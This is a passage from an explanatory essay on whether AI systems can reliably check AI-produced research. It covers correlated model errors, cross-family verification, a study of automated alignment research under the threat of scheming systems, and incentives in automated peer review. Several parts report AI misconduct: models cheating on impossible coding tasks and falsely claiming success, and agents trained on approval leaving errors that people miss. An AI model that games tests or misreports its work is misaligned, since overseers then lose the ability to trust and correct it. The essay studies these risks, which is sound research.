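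Later results also suggest that models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

None of these studies asked models to find errors in papers, a task that favours models more than voting does because a person can check an error that only one model reports. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives,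 because nobody can tell which answer is correct. If one of 15 checkers points to a faulty line of code, a person can look at that line, though someone also has to investigate every checker's false alarms.

### Does a different model help?

The obvious remedy is to have one company's model check another's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measured how much a checker improves accuracy if people keep only the answers it accepts. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves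 or their own family.

In Song's tests, adding a second model also helped, but the results don't show whether it helped because it was different or because it was better at finding these errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that Claude had missed (31%), though it too did worse on these than on the full set (43%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and that difference could be due to chance.

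The same problem affects *PROVE* (2026), which tested how well models check answers to questions about medical images. Checks by another model separated right from wrong answers better than self-checks did. However, GPT-5.4 checked even its own answers well, while the other models were much worse at checking theirs, so a stronger checker may explain much of the gain.

Using models from different companies may also reduce shared errors less than expected. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates and did not show that errors were more similar within model families than between them.

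How easily an error is caught also depends on the writer's ability. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and all three identified errors by the weakest solution writer more easily than errors by the two stronger ones. This may again be selection, since a stronger writer makes fewer obvious mistakes. If the same holds for papers, better AI writers would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be hard to find.

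A different, strong model still seems a sensible choice of checker. But an editor who counts two models' approval as two independent checks will be overconfident.

### Research that nobody can grade reliably

In the examples so far, someone could eventually establish whether the checker was right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider research where this may be impossible. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some developers hope that AI agents will do much of this research for future, more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they don't covertly pursue a hidden objective. They argue that the plan could fail anyway:

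1. Before releasing a new system, developers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the system is to be scheming.
2. Producing this assessment involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that people accept, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.
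4. Developers can't safely learn from a mistaken assessment by releasing the system and seeing what happens.

The result could be a convincing but wrong assessment that leads developers to release a dangerous system.

Deciding what an indirect test shows is one task of the kind described in the second premise. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to test it in artificial situations and judge how much its behaviour there reveals.

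Errors can also come from combining studies that share assumptions. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten studies then gives a result that is twice as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, the odds that the system is safe become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same untested theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one study, which gives odds of 2 to 1. A summary that treated them as independent would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.1% when it should be about 33%, even if every study were correct about what it measured.

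Human researchers also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Besides the effect of training on approval, they give four reasons. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. Studies produced by the same model may have more errors in common than studies by different people. Agents may also produce too many studies for people to review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

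Disagreements among referees and the history of science support the second premise well. The evidence for the third is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. These failures show that agents can produce misleading work, but people detected them. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are easy to catch, but are concerned about how errors may change as the work becomes harder to judge.

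The fourth premise is why they consider alignment research a special case. In most fields, later work corrects many mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory forced them to give up the idea. This process works well where claims are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. If the tutoring paper is wrong, schools may waste money, but a later trial can reveal the mistake. A mistaken safety assessment of an AI system could cause serious harm before anyone discovers the error, and by then the unsafe system might already be helping to assess its successor.

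This argument applies most strongly to systems more capable than people. Developers can test weaker systems and learn from their failures, and a gradual release might reveal small problems before large ones. The argument holds only if problems stay hidden until they are severe, which is possible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not show that it is likely.

They discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm when nobody can grade the original task. Or they could divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, but someone still has to combine the smaller judgements, which may share assumptions. A more immediate proposal is to test agents on finished research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training. Evaluators could then compare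 the agents' judgements with the known outcomes.

The second and third premises still matter for ordinary papers. There are often no clear criteria for judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and this is where the agent's TabPFN paper went wrong. But other researchers can usually repeat the work, so a mistake is less likely to be both undetected and irreversible.

### What automated reviewers encourage

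The prospect of automated review can distort what people work on, much as training on approval can distort an agent's work. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, therefore frames the choice of what to check as a problem of reward design. Nobody can observe scientific quality directly, so an automated reviewer has to use signs of it, such as whether a result replicates or whether the authors registered their analysis in advance. If those signs affect which papers get accepted, authors will put more effort into them and less into work that the reviewer can't measure, such as better theories or better measurements. Even an honest author may spend a week answering 40 automated comments and never ask whether the paper's test measures the right skill.

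Hullman considers current automated review systems well suited to checking that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its references exist and its code gives the reported numbers. She thinks researchers have not justified using automated review to rank papers by signs of scientific value.

A false result can replicate repeatedly if every study shares the same flaw. Suppose the maths test in the tutoring study consists of long word problems, and the tutoring improves only reading. Pupils will then understand the questions better, and every new trial that uses this test will find a gain in "maths". A reviewer that rewards replication would favour this false claim over a true one that is harder to measure.

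Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculated that knowing whether a result had replicated did not improve decisions about whether the reported effect had the right direction. It did help in judging how large the effect was compared with the noise in the data. The usefulness of such evidence therefore depends on the decision. She wants developers of review tools to state which decision each check should inform, why it should help, when it will fail, and how authors may respond to it.

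Economics has a well-established theory that people shift effort towards whatever earns a reward, but Hullman has no measurements of authors doing this under AI review. The closest example comes from Kirgis and colleagues' study, where AI authors answered criticism of their designs with caveats. Human authors might do the same, or they might welcome the criticism and fix their designs.

On an optimistic view, automated reviewers could make useful tests much easier to run. An agent can repeat an analysis with every reasonable choice of variables and exclusions. This could catch an honest researcher who tried several analyses and came to believe the most flattering one. Authors preparing for such a test would have to find results that hold up under it, so rewarding papers that pass would encourage better research.

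But AI also makes it easier to search for an analysis that gives a desired result. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which a typical economics paper would need about 7,000 robustness checks, up from roughly 50, to keep false findings from becoming more common. She doubts that so many would help unless experts can say which analyses are reasonable. Robustness tests are good at exposing results that depend on one choice, but poor at exposing errors that every analysis shares, such as a flawed measurement. So if 90% of the analyses agree with a paper, its claim doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being true.

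### More claims than people can settle

Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, expects the main difficulty to move from producing research to deciding what to believe. He calls this adjudication and divides it into three questions:

- Is the claim coherent?
- Did the researchers test it properly and interpret the results correctly?
- Would new data give a similar result?

Briggs, a social scientist, thinks AI will soon be able to do most of the work on the first two, because they mainly use existing information. The third requires people to collect new data, which AI does not make nearly as cheap.

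Briggs expects AI to make adjudication worse at first. The number of plausible papers can grow with AI's abilities, while the number of replications grows only as fast as people can collect data. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 claims a year and can retest 50 of them, or 5%, with new data. If they publish 4,000 but can still retest only 50, the share falls to 1.25%. He also points out that a paper used to show that someone thought its question was worth months of work. When an agent can produce a theory and a matching analysis in a day, a paper is much weaker evidence of that. And journals will probably continue to prefer statistically significant results.

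This is a forecast, and there is no data on how fast either side is growing. Its first step is plausible, and alarms from checkers add to the same review queue. For example, reviewing the long list of alleged problems in Saez and Zucman's papers would require people who know tax data well, and AI has not increased their number.

The existing system is also easy to improve on. Briggs says that statistically significant estimates in political science are about three times as large when first published as when other researchers replicate them. He expects much of the new, cheap research to be good. He thinks AI could eventually retest some claims automatically, for instance whenever a regular survey publishes new answers, so nobody would have to decide which of those claims were worth retesting.

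Researchers would still have to choose which claims to retest when that requires new experiments. If they choose well, the falling share of retested claims matters less, because many papers have little influence. In the example, 50 retests could cover every claim that a government plans to act on. Briggs suggests looking for claims that influential papers cite often but nobody has replicated, and for betting markets in which informed people disagree about whether a result will hold up.

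### Checking while the research is under way

These arguments mostly apply to checking that begins when a paper is finished, but checking could start much earlier. An agent could test every change to the tutoring team's program and flag that the maths column contains reading scores. The team would see the flag on the day someone wrote the faulty line, before anyone had come up with an explanation for the result.

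Frequent checks would also produce false alarms, but perhaps not too many. If a team changes its program 200 times and the checker wrongly objects to 2% of the changes, the team has to dismiss four objections over the whole project. At 20%, it has to dismiss 40 and might start ignoring the checker.

Complete logs could make hard errors easier to find. In the selection example, if access to the code, data and logs raised both the authors' and the journal's chance of finding a hard error from 10% to 50%, 18 errors would remain after the authors' check and about 6 after the journal's. Even with four times as many papers, about 23 errors would remain, fewer than the 26 that remained before authors used the checker, so better access would more than offset the selection problem, though not remove it. Luo and colleagues' checker also did much better with logs and code, although mostly on problems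 that the researchers had inserted themselves.

Song's own study, though honest, had two problems that a reader of the paper could not have found. Song found them before the final analysis by using Claude Code to check the results against the records of all 900 reviews. Fourteen reviews had failed, for example because a model timed out, but were counted in the data as finding no errors. In another set of reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so Song could not confirm that they were a model's real output and excluded the set.

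The corrected analysis also weakened Song's earlier claim that Claude found more errors in a new session than in the session where it had written the work. That test used only the first of three runs. With all the usable runs, the difference was small and could be due to chance. However, the reviews by Claude had no raw output on file, so Song describes the remaining ones as unverified, a problem researchers can avoid only by keeping logs from the start.

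Independent reruns address shared blind spots more directly. A second agent can recalculate the answer from the raw data without seeing the first agent's code or results. Even if both agents share a false belief about what the result should be, the calculation can contradict it. However, both may fill a gap in the paper's description with the same wrong guess. Even so, because the two calculations could have disagreed, their agreement is better evidence than two models' opinions of the same text.

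These practices are feasible now for research done on computers, but nobody has measured how many serious errors they prevent. They also depend on authors keeping full records and journals asking for those records.

### Observations that would favour each side

A fall in the number of errors that automated checkers report each year could mean that papers are improving or that the remaining errors are harder to find. To help distinguish between these explanations, a conference could have experts examine a random sample of its papers every year, with the code and data, and spend the same number of hours on each paper.

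If the checkers reported fewer errors while the experts found at least as many serious ones per paper as before, that would suggest errors are becoming harder to catch. If the experts also found fewer, even in papers that had passed every automated check, that would support the optimists' view. The sample would have to include papers written with and without AI, and the experts should not know which are which. The experts could miss the hardest errors too, so the conference would need to retest some of the main claims with new data.

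The best test for shared blind spots would use errors that a model made by accident while analysing real data. Researchers could ask that model, and another that is equally good at finding other models' errors, to check the analyses. If the second model found many more of the errors, using a different model to check the work would be an effective defence. If both missed the same ones, checks would also need something besides a model's judgement, such as a fresh calculation or a new experiment.
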